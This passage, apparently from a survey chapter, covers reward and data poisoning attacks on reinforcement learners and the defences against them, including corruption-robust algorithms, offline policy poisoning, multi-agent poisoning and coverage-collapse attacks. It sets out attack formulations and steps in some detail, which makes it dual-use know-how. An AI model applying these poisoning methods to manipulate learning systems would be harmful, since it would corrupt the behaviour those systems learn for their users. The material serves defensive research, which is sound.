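All these attackers know the true rewards and transitions. Sun and colleagues object that this is plausible when the states fit in a small table but hard to achieve in large environments. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study an attacker without this knowledge. Their example is a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews on a shopping platform but knows little about the market or the platform's ranking algorithm. The attacker sees only the states, actions and genuine rewards, and can replace the rewards before a learner receives them.

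The attack, called U2, relies on many learners taking turns in the same environment, as when several virtual assistants each learn a similar task. For the first learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. All policies then look equally good, so a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in any environment cannot safely stop trying any of them. The paper proves that such learners visit every state and try every action often enough for the attacker to estimate the real rewards and transitions from their exploration.

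The estimates are consistent with a range of environments, so the attacker chooses reward reductions that make the target policy best in all of them. Suppose the attacker in the two-state example has established that the reward is between 0.95 and 1.05 for working and between 0.35 and 0.45 for resting. In the worst case, the rewards are 1.05 and 0.35. A margin of 0.1 requires the reward for resting to exceed the reward for working by 0.2, so the attacker has to lower the reward for working by 0.9. An attacker who knew the true rewards would have to lower it by only 0.8. More exploration narrows the range but leaves fewer learners to attack.

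The paper measures cost as the change to the reward plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ whenever the learner departs from the target policy, averaged over all steps and learners. The early learners increase both terms because they receive false rewards at nearly every step and do not learn the target policy. With suitable settings, the total is not much higher than for the best known attacker with full knowledge. But the attack needs a population of learners and assumes that they all have sublinear regret.

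### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

The algorithms in the previous section protect a learner by assuming a limit on the total corruption. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) set no limit and instead assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. Their planner receives a poisoned reward table and knows the true transitions. The attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, subject to a margin $\epsilon_\dagger$. In the two-state example, the smallest such attack moves each reward by 0.4, so the planner receives 0.6 for "work" and 0.8 for "rest".

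The target policy is easy to identify, because it is the best policy under the poisoned rewards. An attacker who makes no unnecessary changes also leaves a trace. If it has altered the rewards to make a neighbour look worse, that neighbour ends up exactly $\epsilon_\dagger$ below the target, since pushing it any lower would cost more. For a neighbour that is further below, the attacker had no need to interfere. Let $\psi^\pi$ list the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking each action in each state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true rewards must have the form

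$$R = \widehat R + \sum_{(s,a)} c_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}\right), \qquad c_{s,a} \ge 0,$$

where the sum covers only the neighbours at exactly that distance.

In the example, both neighbours earn 0.7 and the target earns 0.8, so both neighbours are suspicious if the margin is 0.1. The formula then gives true rewards of $0.6 + x$ for "work" and $0.8 - x$ for "rest" in each state, for some unknown $x \ge 0$. The real value of $x$ is 0.4, but the planner can't distinguish it from any other non-negative value.

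The defence chooses the policy with the best worst case over all these possibilities. A policy that rests more than half the time could do arbitrarily badly, since $x$ might be very large. A policy that works half the time earns

$$0.5\,(0.6 + x) + 0.5\,(0.8 - x) = 0.7$$

whatever $x$ is. Working more often would earn less than 0.7 if $x$ were zero. The planner therefore chooses at random, with equal chances. Its true reward is 0.7 per step, compared with 0.4 if it trusted the poisoned table and 1 if it knew the true one.

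In general, the planner maximises the poisoned score over policies whose true score cannot be lower than their poisoned score. This is a linear programme that standard software solves efficiently. The planner can calculate the defended policy's poisoned score, which is a lower bound on its true score. In the example, both scores are 0.7.

Banihashem and colleagues also bound how much reward the attack still costs the defended planner. When actions do not affect which states the agent visits, let $L$ be the true reward that an undefended planner loses and $\widehat\Delta$ the amount by which the defended policy trails the target under the poisoned rewards. The defended planner loses at most

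$$\max\left(\widehat\Delta,\ \tfrac12\,(L + \epsilon_\dagger) + \widehat\Delta - \epsilon_\dagger\right).$$

In the example, $L$ is 0.6 and $\widehat\Delta$ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.35. The actual loss is 0.3. A weaker bound holds when actions have a small effect on the states visited. If the effect is large enough, the defended policy can do worse than the target policy under some of the possible true rewards, though it still achieves its guaranteed minimum.

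The planner has to know the attacker's margin or assume an upper limit on it, and a limit that is too low or too high is harmful. If the margin is above the limit, no neighbour looks suspicious and the planner adopts the target policy. For example, an attacker could defeat a planner that assumes a margin of at most 0.2 by using 0.3, which means moving each reward by 0.6 rather than 0.4. If there was no attack, a high limit makes the planner distrust genuine rewards. Suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for "work" and 0.8 for "rest". The defended planner still splits its time evenly and earns 0.7 per step instead of 0.8. The reward table is the same whether or not an attack took place, so the planner cannot tell from it whether to defend itself. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge of the true rewards could rule out some possibilities.

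Their experiments used a navigation task with nine states and a grid with 18 states. In the navigation task, the true score was −0.26 for the target policy and 0.45 for the best policy. In the grid, the target policy scored −1.75 and the best policy −0.70. In both, the defence scored well above the target policy whenever the assumed limit was at least as large as the attacker's margin.

The defence is more fragile when the planner's copy of the rewards is noisy. It flags neighbours that trail the target by the margin, to within 0.0001, and random noise added after the attack hides some of them. Widening the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score without noise, because the planner then suspected neighbours the attacker had never touched. Even with noise, the defended planner did better than an undefended one.

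The guarantee also holds only if the attacker uses the attack the planner expects. If the attacker in the example had lowered only "work", as it would against a learner that acts as it goes, the planner would see 0.2 for "work" and 0.4 for "rest". Both neighbours would trail by exactly 0.1, but the planner would not consider the true rewards of 1 and 0.4, because its formula assumes the attacker raised "rest" as much as it lowered "work". The planner would still earn 0.7 here by splitting its time evenly, but the proof would no longer cover this case.

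## Reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate corruption

The defence by Banihashem and colleagues protects a planner that knows the true transitions. A learner that has to discover the transitions by acting can adapt the idea behind robust bandit algorithms, whose regret grows only gradually with a corruption budget $C$. This is harder with multiple states, because a false observation in one state distorts the learner's estimates for others.

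### How one false transition spreads

UCBVI, a standard algorithm that extends UCB to MDPs, works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each state and action it computes

$$\bar Q_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a), \qquad b(s,a) \approx H\sqrt{\frac{\log(SAHT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $\hat r$ is the average reward that the learner has observed, $\hat p$ is the observed frequency of each next state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the learner has taken action $a$ in state $s$. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps in an episode and $T$ steps in total. $\bar V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest value of $\bar Q_{h+1}$ over the actions in state $s'$, so an error in the value of one state enters the estimates for every state that leads to it.

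Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The learner walks through rooms 1 to 10, one per step, and then opens a door to a room that gives a reward of 1 in each of the last ten steps, so every room on the way has a value of 10. The learner has opened the door 20 times, but an attacker made it lead to an empty room once. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the estimated value of room 10 falls to 9.5, and so do the estimates for rooms 1 to 9. A single false reward for opening the door would have changed these estimates by at most 0.05. If another route out of room 1 has a value of 9.7, it now looks better, and a learner that takes it no longer visits room 10, where it could have corrected the mistake.

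*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret when an adversary may corrupt both transitions and rewards and the learner sees only the outcomes of its own actions. In the paper's model, most episodes follow one fixed MDP, but the adversary may substitute a different one before any episode. $C$ is the number of episodes it corrupts. The adversary is weak, meaning that it sees the learner's randomised policy but not the actions the learner will draw from it.

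They explain why three existing approaches fall short. Optimistic algorithms such as UCBVI share UCB's weakness to corruption in the early rounds. Arm elimination, which chooses evenly among the actions it has not yet dropped, can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the episode length $H$. For example, a lock might open only after the right sequence of 20 binary digits, with the state showing after each digit whether the sequence is still correct. A learner that picks digits at random would open the lock about once in a million episodes. UCBVI would find the digits much faster because its bonuses draw it towards states it has rarely seen. Algorithms in the style of Exp3 and Tsallis-INF work for bandits, but it was unclear how they could use feedback from corrupted transitions.

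### Layers that switch during an episode

Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, combines optimism with elimination. It runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of UCBVI as layers, as the 2018 bandit algorithm ran copies of arm elimination. Layer $\ell$ learns from at most about a $2^{-\ell}$ share of the episodes, so little corruption reaches the slower layers, and a small extra bonus covers it.

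In a bandit, a slow layer corrects a fast one by dropping arms. In an MDP, the layers may visit different states. False data can lead a fast layer into a part of the environment that the slow layer's policy never enters, so the slow layer has no observations with which to correct it. To prevent this, SUPERVISED.C can switch layers in the middle of an episode. It starts in layer 1, and at each step it moves from the current layer $\ell$ to a slower layer $n$ with probability

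$$\frac{1}{2nH}\,2^{-(n-\ell)}.$$

During an episode, the algorithm never moves back from a slower layer to a faster one. With 20 steps per episode, the chance of switching from layer 1 to layer 6 at any one step is 1 in 7,680. After a switch, the slower layer continues from whatever state the faster layer reached and observes what that state leads to. The algorithm stores the whole episode in the data of the last layer it used.

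UCBVI also never permanently rules out an action. It only avoids the action while another has a higher upper bound. SUPERVISED.C therefore computes a lower bound for every Q-value as well, by subtracting the bonus. If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound in the same state, the layer removes the first action for that episode and passes the remaining actions to the next faster layer. Slow layers have little data, so each layer also calculates bounds from the data of all layers. These bounds include an extra bonus of $2^\ell H^2/N(s,a)$, enough to cover $2^\ell$ corrupted episodes. The layer uses whichever bound is tighter.

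With high probability, the regret is

$$(C+1)\cdot\widetilde O\big(\min\{\sqrt{SAT},\ \text{GapComplexity}\} + AS(C+S)\big)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(H).$$

GapComplexity is small when the wrong actions are much worse than the right ones, and it does not grow with $T$, so regret in such environments grows only logarithmically with $T$. When $C$ is a constant, the dependence on $S$, $A$ and $T$ matches the best possible without corruption. But $C$ multiplies $\sqrt T$. With 20 states, five actions and a million steps, $\sqrt{SAT}$ is 10,000, so 100 corrupted episodes push the worst-case bound above the number of steps, where it guarantees nothing.

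### From a product to a sum

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* introduced BARBAR-RL, the first algorithm for this problem with a regret bound that adds a corruption term to $\sqrt T$ instead of multiplying the two. The bound also measures corruption by size, with separate totals $C_r$ for rewards and $C_p$ for transitions. If the adversary lowers one transition probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises another by 0.1 at one step of one episode, $C_p$ rises by 0.2. Lykouris and colleagues would count the whole episode as corrupted.

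BARBAR-RL treats each policy as an arm of the bandit algorithm BARBAR. It cannot run every policy, so it stores the next state and reward from each real step, sorted by state and action. To evaluate a policy, it simulates episodes by drawing these records one after another. If the records for some state and action run out too often, it runs that policy in the real environment to collect more. The number of real episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, and the natural logarithm is about 32 for the 95 trillion policies in the earlier example.

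If this procedure takes far more episodes than it should, the adversary has very probably corrupted the transitions by more than a known amount. The learner then discards the data and repeats the epoch. The regret, leaving out $S$, $A$, $H$ and logarithms, is

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\ 1/\Delta\} + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best policy and the next best. If the adversary corrupts only rewards, $C_p$ is zero and the regret grows in proportion to $C_r$. Transition corruption adds a squared term because the adversary can attack in two stages. It first changes the transitions without being detected, so that the learner finishes an epoch with wrong estimates. In the next epoch it corrupts just enough to force one restart after another, and the learner goes on using the wrong estimates. If $C_p$ and $C_r$ are both 500 over a million episodes, the bound is about 502,000,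 of which $\sqrt T$ contributes only 1,000.

The paper also covers a strong adversary. Because random sampling cannot hide the learner's choices from this adversary, the learner drops policies permanently and uses much wider confidence intervals. The regret is then of order $\sqrt T + (C_p + C_r)^2$.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed the squared term. Wu and colleagues had already designed an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T + C$ when $C$ is known, and had proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Wei and colleagues' method, COBE, achieves the same order without knowing $C$ by running several copies of such an algorithm, each with a different guess at $C$.

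For a million episodes, the guesses at the total corruption start at roughly 1,000 ($\sqrt T$) and double from there. COBE randomly picks the first copy about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. The adversary has to commit to its changes before this draw, so a copy that runs a quarter of the time receives about a quarter of the corruption. The copy with a guess of 2,000 therefore has to tolerate only about 500, as does the copy with a guess of 4,000, which runs an eighth of the time. Because every copy has to tolerate about the same amount, a higher guess doesn't make the learner lose more.

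COBE then compares how much reward the copies earn, after dividing each copy's total by the probability of picking it. Every copy does well if all the guesses are high enough, so if a copy earns less than one with a higher guess, by more than chance and the assumed corruption can explain, its guess was too low. COBE drops it and restarts with the next guess as the lowest. A copy whose guess is too low can stay if it earns as much as the others, since it does little harm. For $C = 1{,}000$ and a million episodes, the regret is of order 2,000, ignoring constants and the factors for $S$, $A$ and $H$. A more elaborate version, G-COBE, replaces $\sqrt T$ with $1/\Delta$ when that is smaller.

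### When the states do not fit in a table

In a linear MDP, a list of $d$ features describes each state and action, and both rewards and transitions are linear in the features. Lykouris and colleagues extended SUPERVISED.C to linear MDPs, but $C^2$ multiplies $\sqrt T$ in the resulting regret bound. Wei and colleagues show that a standard algorithm with a straightforward extension for corruption can have regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$ even if the adversary corrupts at most $C$ rounds. For $C = 1{,}000$ and a million rounds, $\sqrt{CT}$ is about 32,000, while $\sqrt T + C$ is 2,000. Wei and colleagues reached $\sqrt T + C$ for linear MDPs, but their algorithm takes too long to run.

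The weighted regression of He and colleagues solved this problem for linear bandits by limiting the influence of observations about which the learner is uncertain. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to MDPs and nonlinear functions. A linear learner can compute its uncertainty from the features, but a general one has no such formula. Ye and colleagues therefore take pairs of functions that might describe the Q-values and compare how much they could disagree about the new state and action with how much they disagree on the data so far. If two functions fit the past data almost equally well but differ a lot on the new case, the learner is uncertain there and gives that observation a low weight.

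The regret depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting surprising cases. It is the length of the longest sequence in which each state-action pair is new in this sense: two functions can agree on all the earlier pairs and still disagree about this one. For linear functions it is roughly the number of features $d$, and for quadratic functions it is of order $d^2$. If $D$ is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the steps of an episode and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the function class, the regret for a known $C$ is

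$$\widetilde O\big(\sqrt{T H D \ln \mathcal N} + C D\big),$$

with $T$ now counting episodes. This was the first bound for MDPs with general functions in which corruption adds to $\sqrt T$. It also covers a strong adversary. The comparable bound of Wei and colleagues, of order $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, holds for a weaker adversary but applies to a wider class of environments and doesn't require knowing $C$.

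### Why corrupted transitions are harder

If the transitions stay fixed, the adversary can choose new rewards in every episode and the learner can still keep its regret to order $\sqrt T$, measured against the best single policy in hindsight. Some recent algorithms also do much better when the rewards are mostly genuine. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, prove this for policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions in each state directly. The transitions are unknown but nobody may change them. With corrupted losses, the regret is of order

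$$U + \sqrt{UC}, \qquad U = \frac{H^2S^4A\log^2 T}{\Delta_{\min}},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the right action and a wrong one in any state. This has the same form as the Tsallis-INF bound for bandits, and it also measures regret on the altered losses. The same algorithm keeps its regret to order $\sqrt T$ for arbitrary losses and does better still if the losses are small or change slowly. Li and colleagues also prove that some regret from learning the transitions is unavoidable even if the losses never change.

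The lock is harder to learn when the adversary may also choose the transitions. With fixed transitions, the learner can tell from the state after each digit whether it is still on the right track. An adversary that redraws the transitions in every episode can randomly swap the labels "on track" and "off track", so the learner finds out only at the end whether the lock opened. It therefore has to search about a million sequences. A fixed policy that enters the right code regardless of the labels would open the lock every time, so the learner earns about 1 less reward than that policy in nearly every episode.

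Wei and colleagues trace the formal hardness results to two papers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve in this setting. Their proof relates it to learning parities from noisy examples, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that even unlimited computing power would not help, because the learner doesn't receive enough information.

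These results assume that the adversary can change the transitions in every episode. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T + C_p$, where $C_p$ measures only the corruption of the transitions. Suppose the adversary chooses new losses in each of a million episodes but changes the transitions by a total of 1,000. The bound is then of order 2,000, whereas a bound that adds both kinds of corruption would exceed the number of episodes. When the transitions change arbitrarily, $C_p$ is of order $T$ and the bound gives no guarantee, which is consistent with the hardness results. A refined version has regret of order $U + \sqrt{UC_r} + C_p$ when the losses are mostly genuine, where $U$ again depends on the gaps.

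The table leaves out logarithms and all factors except $T$, the corruption and $U$. The papers measure corruption in different ways, so the same $C$ can represent attacks of different sizes. "Tabular" means the states and actions fit in a table.

| Algorithm | Setting | What may be corrupted | Needs to know $C$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPERVISED.C | tabular | rewards and transitions | no | $C\sqrt T + C^2$ |
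| SUPERVISED.C | linear MDP | rewards and transitions | no | $C^2\sqrt T$ |
| BARBAR-RL | tabular | rewards and transitions | no | $\sqrt T + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r)$ |
| Policy elimination from the same paper | tabular, strong adversary | rewards and transitions | no | $\sqrt T + (C_p + C_r)^2$ |
| COBE | tabular | rewards and transitions | no | $\sqrt T + C$ |
| COBE, impractical to compute | linear MDP | rewards and transitions | no | $\sqrt T + C$ |
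| Weighted regression (Ye and colleagues) | general functions, strong adversary | rewards and transitions | yes | $\sqrt T + C$ |
| Policy optimisation (Li and colleagues) | tabular | rewards only | no | $U + \sqrt{UC}$ |
| Algorithm by Jin | tabular | rewards without limit, transitions up to $C_p$ | no | $\sqrt T + C_p$ |

### When a fixed share of episodes is false

These bounds guarantee nothing once the corruption of transitions grows in proportion to $T$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that it often does. If 1% of a chatbot's users are malicious, the number of corrupted conversations grows with the number of users, and each malicious user controls both the rewards and the transitions in their conversation. In their model, a strong adversary can corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes. After seeing each action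 and its outcome, it can replace the reward with any number and the next state with any state.

No learner can be guaranteed to find the best policy under these conditions, even with unlimited data. The adversary can make two slightly different environments look the same, and a policy that is good in one is worse in the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment where, with probability at least ¼, the learned policy falls short of the best by $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the shortfall is 0.5 out of a maximum total discounted reward of 100.

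Their starting point is natural policy gradient, a method that improves a policy in small steps. In each iteration, the learner collects fresh episodes with its current policy and fits a linear function $w^\top\phi(s,a)$ to the total rewards that followed each action, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of the state and action. It then updates the policy by

$$\pi'(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, w^\top\phi(s,a)\big),$$

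so actions with higher estimated values become more likely. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

This method already withstands an adversary whose false rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner averages 1,000 totals, each between 0 and 10, and ten of them are false, the average moves by at most 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best, and the learner doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. But if false rewards can take any value, ten false totals of minus one million would move the average by about −10,000.

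Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) deals with this by removing suspicious episodes before each update. It uses SEVER, a method from robust statistics, in place of ordinary regression:

1. Fit the linear function to all the data.
2. For each data point, compute the gradient of its squared error, which measures how strongly and in which direction the point pulls on the fit.
3. Find the direction in which these pulls vary most, and score each point by the square of its pull in that direction, measured from the average pull.
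4. If the average score is below a set threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, delete the points above it and fit again.

A false total of minus one million has far more influence than any genuine one, so the filter gives it a very high score and is likely to remove it early. The filter may also remove genuine points with unusual values, which matters little if there are enough genuine points. With this filter, the policy is within order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ of the best even when false rewards can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives 0.32, compared with 0.1 for the bounded case and 0.01 for the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much a better method could reduce this difference.

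The guarantees also assume that the learner can start its episodes from states that cover the environment well. Without that assumption, the learner has to explore, and the paper's best bound is of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ when $\varepsilon$ is known. The factor $d^2$ makes this bound useless for problems with many features.

Zhang and colleagues built a neural-network version of FPG on TRPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO on six robot control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a constant between 1 and 64, and tuned the constant against each algorithm. Plain TRPO learned well without an attack but failed completely on all six tasks under the strongest attack. FPG matched the unattacked performance of TRPO both with and without the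 attack. In one demonstration with a constant of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO ran backwards, while one trained with FPG ran forwards.

On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, plain TRPO coped with small constants (1, 2 and 4), as the theory for bounded rewards predicts, and the filter removed more of the false data as the constant grew. The experiments provide less evidence about how the filter would handle an attacker who designs false episodes to look ordinary to it, because the attacker could tune only the size of the constant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best attack on a deep learner is an unsolved problem, and they used only three random seeds per experiment.

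### Which of these algorithms can be run

FPG is the only one of these methods with results on neural networks. The others have only theoretical results, for different reasons. BARBAR-RL's computing time grows with the number of policies, so it is too slow even for the environment with 20 states. SUPERVISED.C is efficient in theory for tables and linear MDPs, but Zhang and colleagues consider its layered structure too complicated to implement easily. COBE reaches $\sqrt T + C$ efficiently only if the states fit in a table.

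Large constants are another obstacle. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps per episode, a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, $U$ in the policy optimisation bound is about 150 billion, although the learner cannot lose more than 10 million in total. The bound describes how regret grows over very long runs, but it gives no useful limit on regret in a run of this length.

The weighted regression of Ye and colleagues is closer to practice because it is efficient whenever the learner can solve the regression. However, its guarantee requires a small eluder dimension, and Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had shown the dimension to be small only for linear and closely related functions.

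FPG is also hard to scale to large networks, because SEVER has to analyse a matrix with one row per data point and one column per network parameter. For 10,000 data points and a million parameters, that is 10 billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, in every round of filtering. Zhang and colleagues say that scaling to larger networks mainly requires a more efficient filter. They did not test whether the approach also protects other algorithms such as PPO and SAC.

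## Poisoned rewards in a fixed dataset

An offline learner cannot test a suspicious record by trying the action again. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed how to make such a learner adopt a target policy by changing only the logged rewards.

### The smallest edit to a log

The victim has $T$ records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. For every state and action it averages the logged rewards to get $\hat R(s,a)$, and it uses the observed frequency of each next state as the transition probability $\hat P$. It then plans the best policy for this estimated environment. The attacker knows the records and the method, and solves

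$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\quad & \|r - r^0\|_\alpha\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat R(s,a) = \frac{1}{N(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t,\\
& Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[Q(s',\pi_\dagger(s'))\big],\\
& Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \epsilon \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi_\dagger(s).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r^0$ lists the genuine rewards, $N(s,a)$ counts the records of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how the attacker's changes are added up. Planning normally requires the maximum Q-value in the next state, which is not linear. The last constraint makes the target's action the best one in every state, so the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's Q-value. Every constraint is then linear, the problem is convex for any $\alpha \ge 1$, and standard software can find the attack with the smallest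 total change.

The attacker's problem always has a solution if the log contains every action in every state and rewards can take any value, because the attacker can choose any table of Q-values that favours the target policy and compute the one reward table that produces it.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with logged rewards of 1 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. The attacker wants the learner to value the second action 0.1 above the first. Since both actions lead to the same state, only the average rewards matter, and the attacker has to change their difference by 0.7. Ma and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack shifts all records of the same state and action equally. If the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes ($\alpha = 2$), they split the 0.7 between the two actions as follows.

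| Records of first action | Records of second action | Change to each first-action reward | Change to each second-action reward | Cost ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.35 | +0.35 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.35 | +0.35 | 3.50 |
| 99 | 1 | −0.007 | +0.693 | 0.70 |

In a log of 100 records, promoting the action with one record takes a change to the rewards a fifth as large as promoting an action with 50. The average reward of a rarely tried action depends on few records, so a few edits can change it a lot. An attacker who minimises the plain sum of changes ($\alpha = 1$) would change the reward in that single record by 0.7 and leave the other 99 alone.

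In general the cost depends on how bad the target policy is. Let $\Delta(\epsilon)$ be the most by which any other action's Q-value exceeds the target action's in any state, plus the margin. The cheapest attack then costs between

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\epsilon)\,\Big(\min_{s,a}N(s,a)\Big)^{1/\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\epsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

The upper bound comes from raising the target actions' Q-values by $\Delta(\epsilon)/2$ and lowering all the others by the same amount. The lower bound holds because at least one Q-value must change by at least that much. An attacker can calculate both bounds from the clean log before attacking, but the estimate is rough. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the leading factor of the upper bound is 19 times that of the lower bound.

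### Grids and a vehicle

In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, losing 1 on an ordinary cell and 10 on a grey one. Its best route is a detour around the grey cells, but the attacker wants it to take a shorter path through them. With one record for each state and action in the dataset, the attacker's changes to the rewards measured 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards on the same measure.

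When Ma and colleagues minimised the plain sum instead, the attack changed a single reward. The agent stays at the goal forever once it arrives, and every action there originally gives zero reward. The attack raised the reward for "go up" at the goal by 3.27. The agent can then collect this reward at every step after arriving, and because of discounting it gains by arriving sooner, even if that means crossing two grey cells. Checking the rewards along the route would not reveal the change.

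The second kind of victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems such as vehicles. The next state is $As + Ba$ plus noise, and each step has a loss of

$$L(s,a) = \tfrac12 s^\top M s + q^\top s + a^\top N a + c.$$

The controller estimates $A$, $B$ and the loss from logged data, and its best policy is always linear, $a = Ks + k$. The attacker can therefore impose only linear policies that are optimal for some loss of the same form as the controller's. It can ensure that its target policy meets this condition by choosing such a loss and targeting the policy that is optimal for it.

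Finding the smallest edits is harder than in a table because the controller must keep $M$ and $N$ within certain limits when it fits the loss, so the attacker's problem contains the controller's fitting problem. Ma and colleagues made the whole problem convex by requiring the unrestricted fit to satisfy those limits, which may make the edits somewhat larger than necessary.

They tested the attack on a simulated vehicle with 400 logged steps. The genuine loss sends the vehicle to the point (0, 0), and the attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1). The attack left $K$ almost unchanged and shifted $k$ from nearly zero to about (−0.01, 1.35), a constant push along the second axis. The changes to the rewards amounted to 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, editing 10 of the 400 rewards was enough.

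All these victims treat the averages in the log as accurate. According to *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attacks of this kind assume a learner that finds the globally best policy, which is unrealistic for recent offline algorithms. Many of those algorithms penalize actions with little data, which can reverse the conclusion of the example. Suppose a learner subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ from the average of an action with $n$ records. In the log with 99 records of one action and one of the other, the attacker must now close a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.7. If rewards cannot exceed 1, the attacker can raise the single record by only 0.6, so it must lower each of the other 99 by 1.0, almost to zero. The log with five records of each action still needs changes of only 0.35.

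### Several agents and one log

In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) study agents that learn from the same log of past play. The attacker edits each agent's rewards to make the target action a dominant strategy, best for that agent by a margin $\iota$ whatever the others do. The attacker only has to assume that no agent will pick an action that is worse than another in every case.

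Attacking each agent separately, as if it were alone, can waste effort. In their example, two agents each choose 1 or 2 and receive these rewards:

| | Second agent plays 1 | Second agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First agent plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose action 1 always earns an agent 1 more than action 2, whatever the other agent does. An attacker who wants both agents to play action 1 then doesn't need to change any rewards. But suppose also that the two agents chose different actions in 90% of the logged games, with each of the two mismatched pairs making up 45% of the games and each matching pair 5%. If the other agent's moves are ignored, action 1 averages a reward of 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8, so a single-agent attack would edit rewards unnecessarily.

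Wu and colleagues also allow for learners that calculate a range for each reward. The lower end of the target action's range must exceed the upper end of every other action's range by $\iota$. With several steps, errors in the ranges accumulate from the last step backwards, and the attacker computes upper and lower limits on the Q-values in the same order. The problem is still a linear programme, but the attack requires enough records of every joint action, because a learner may assume anything about a combination missing from the log. By their formula, about 20 records of each combination are enough in a one-step game with two agents, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

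Making an action dominant can require large changes to the rewards, since it must be the agent's best choice against every combination of the other agents' actions. If each agent has five actions, there are five such combinations with one opponent and 125 with three. Wu and colleagues prove that for some datasets the required change grows exponentially with the number of agents. They regard this as the trade-off for assuming so little about how the agents reason.

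### Erasing rare behaviour

An attacker can also do damage without changing rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the situations a good policy would meet. If a policy takes each action in a five-step sequence twice as often as the data does, it produces the whole sequence 32 times as often. Zhou and colleagues show that the upper limit on the learner's error can grow with this ratio, so errors on rare sequences may matter a great deal.

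Their attack has four steps:

1. Group similar state-action pairs into a small number of clusters.
2. Describe each short sequence by the clusters it passes through, leaving out repeats.
3. Find the rarest of these patterns.
4. Alter the states and actions in those sequences until they resemble a common pattern, changing no number by more than 5% of the largest entry in its state or action.

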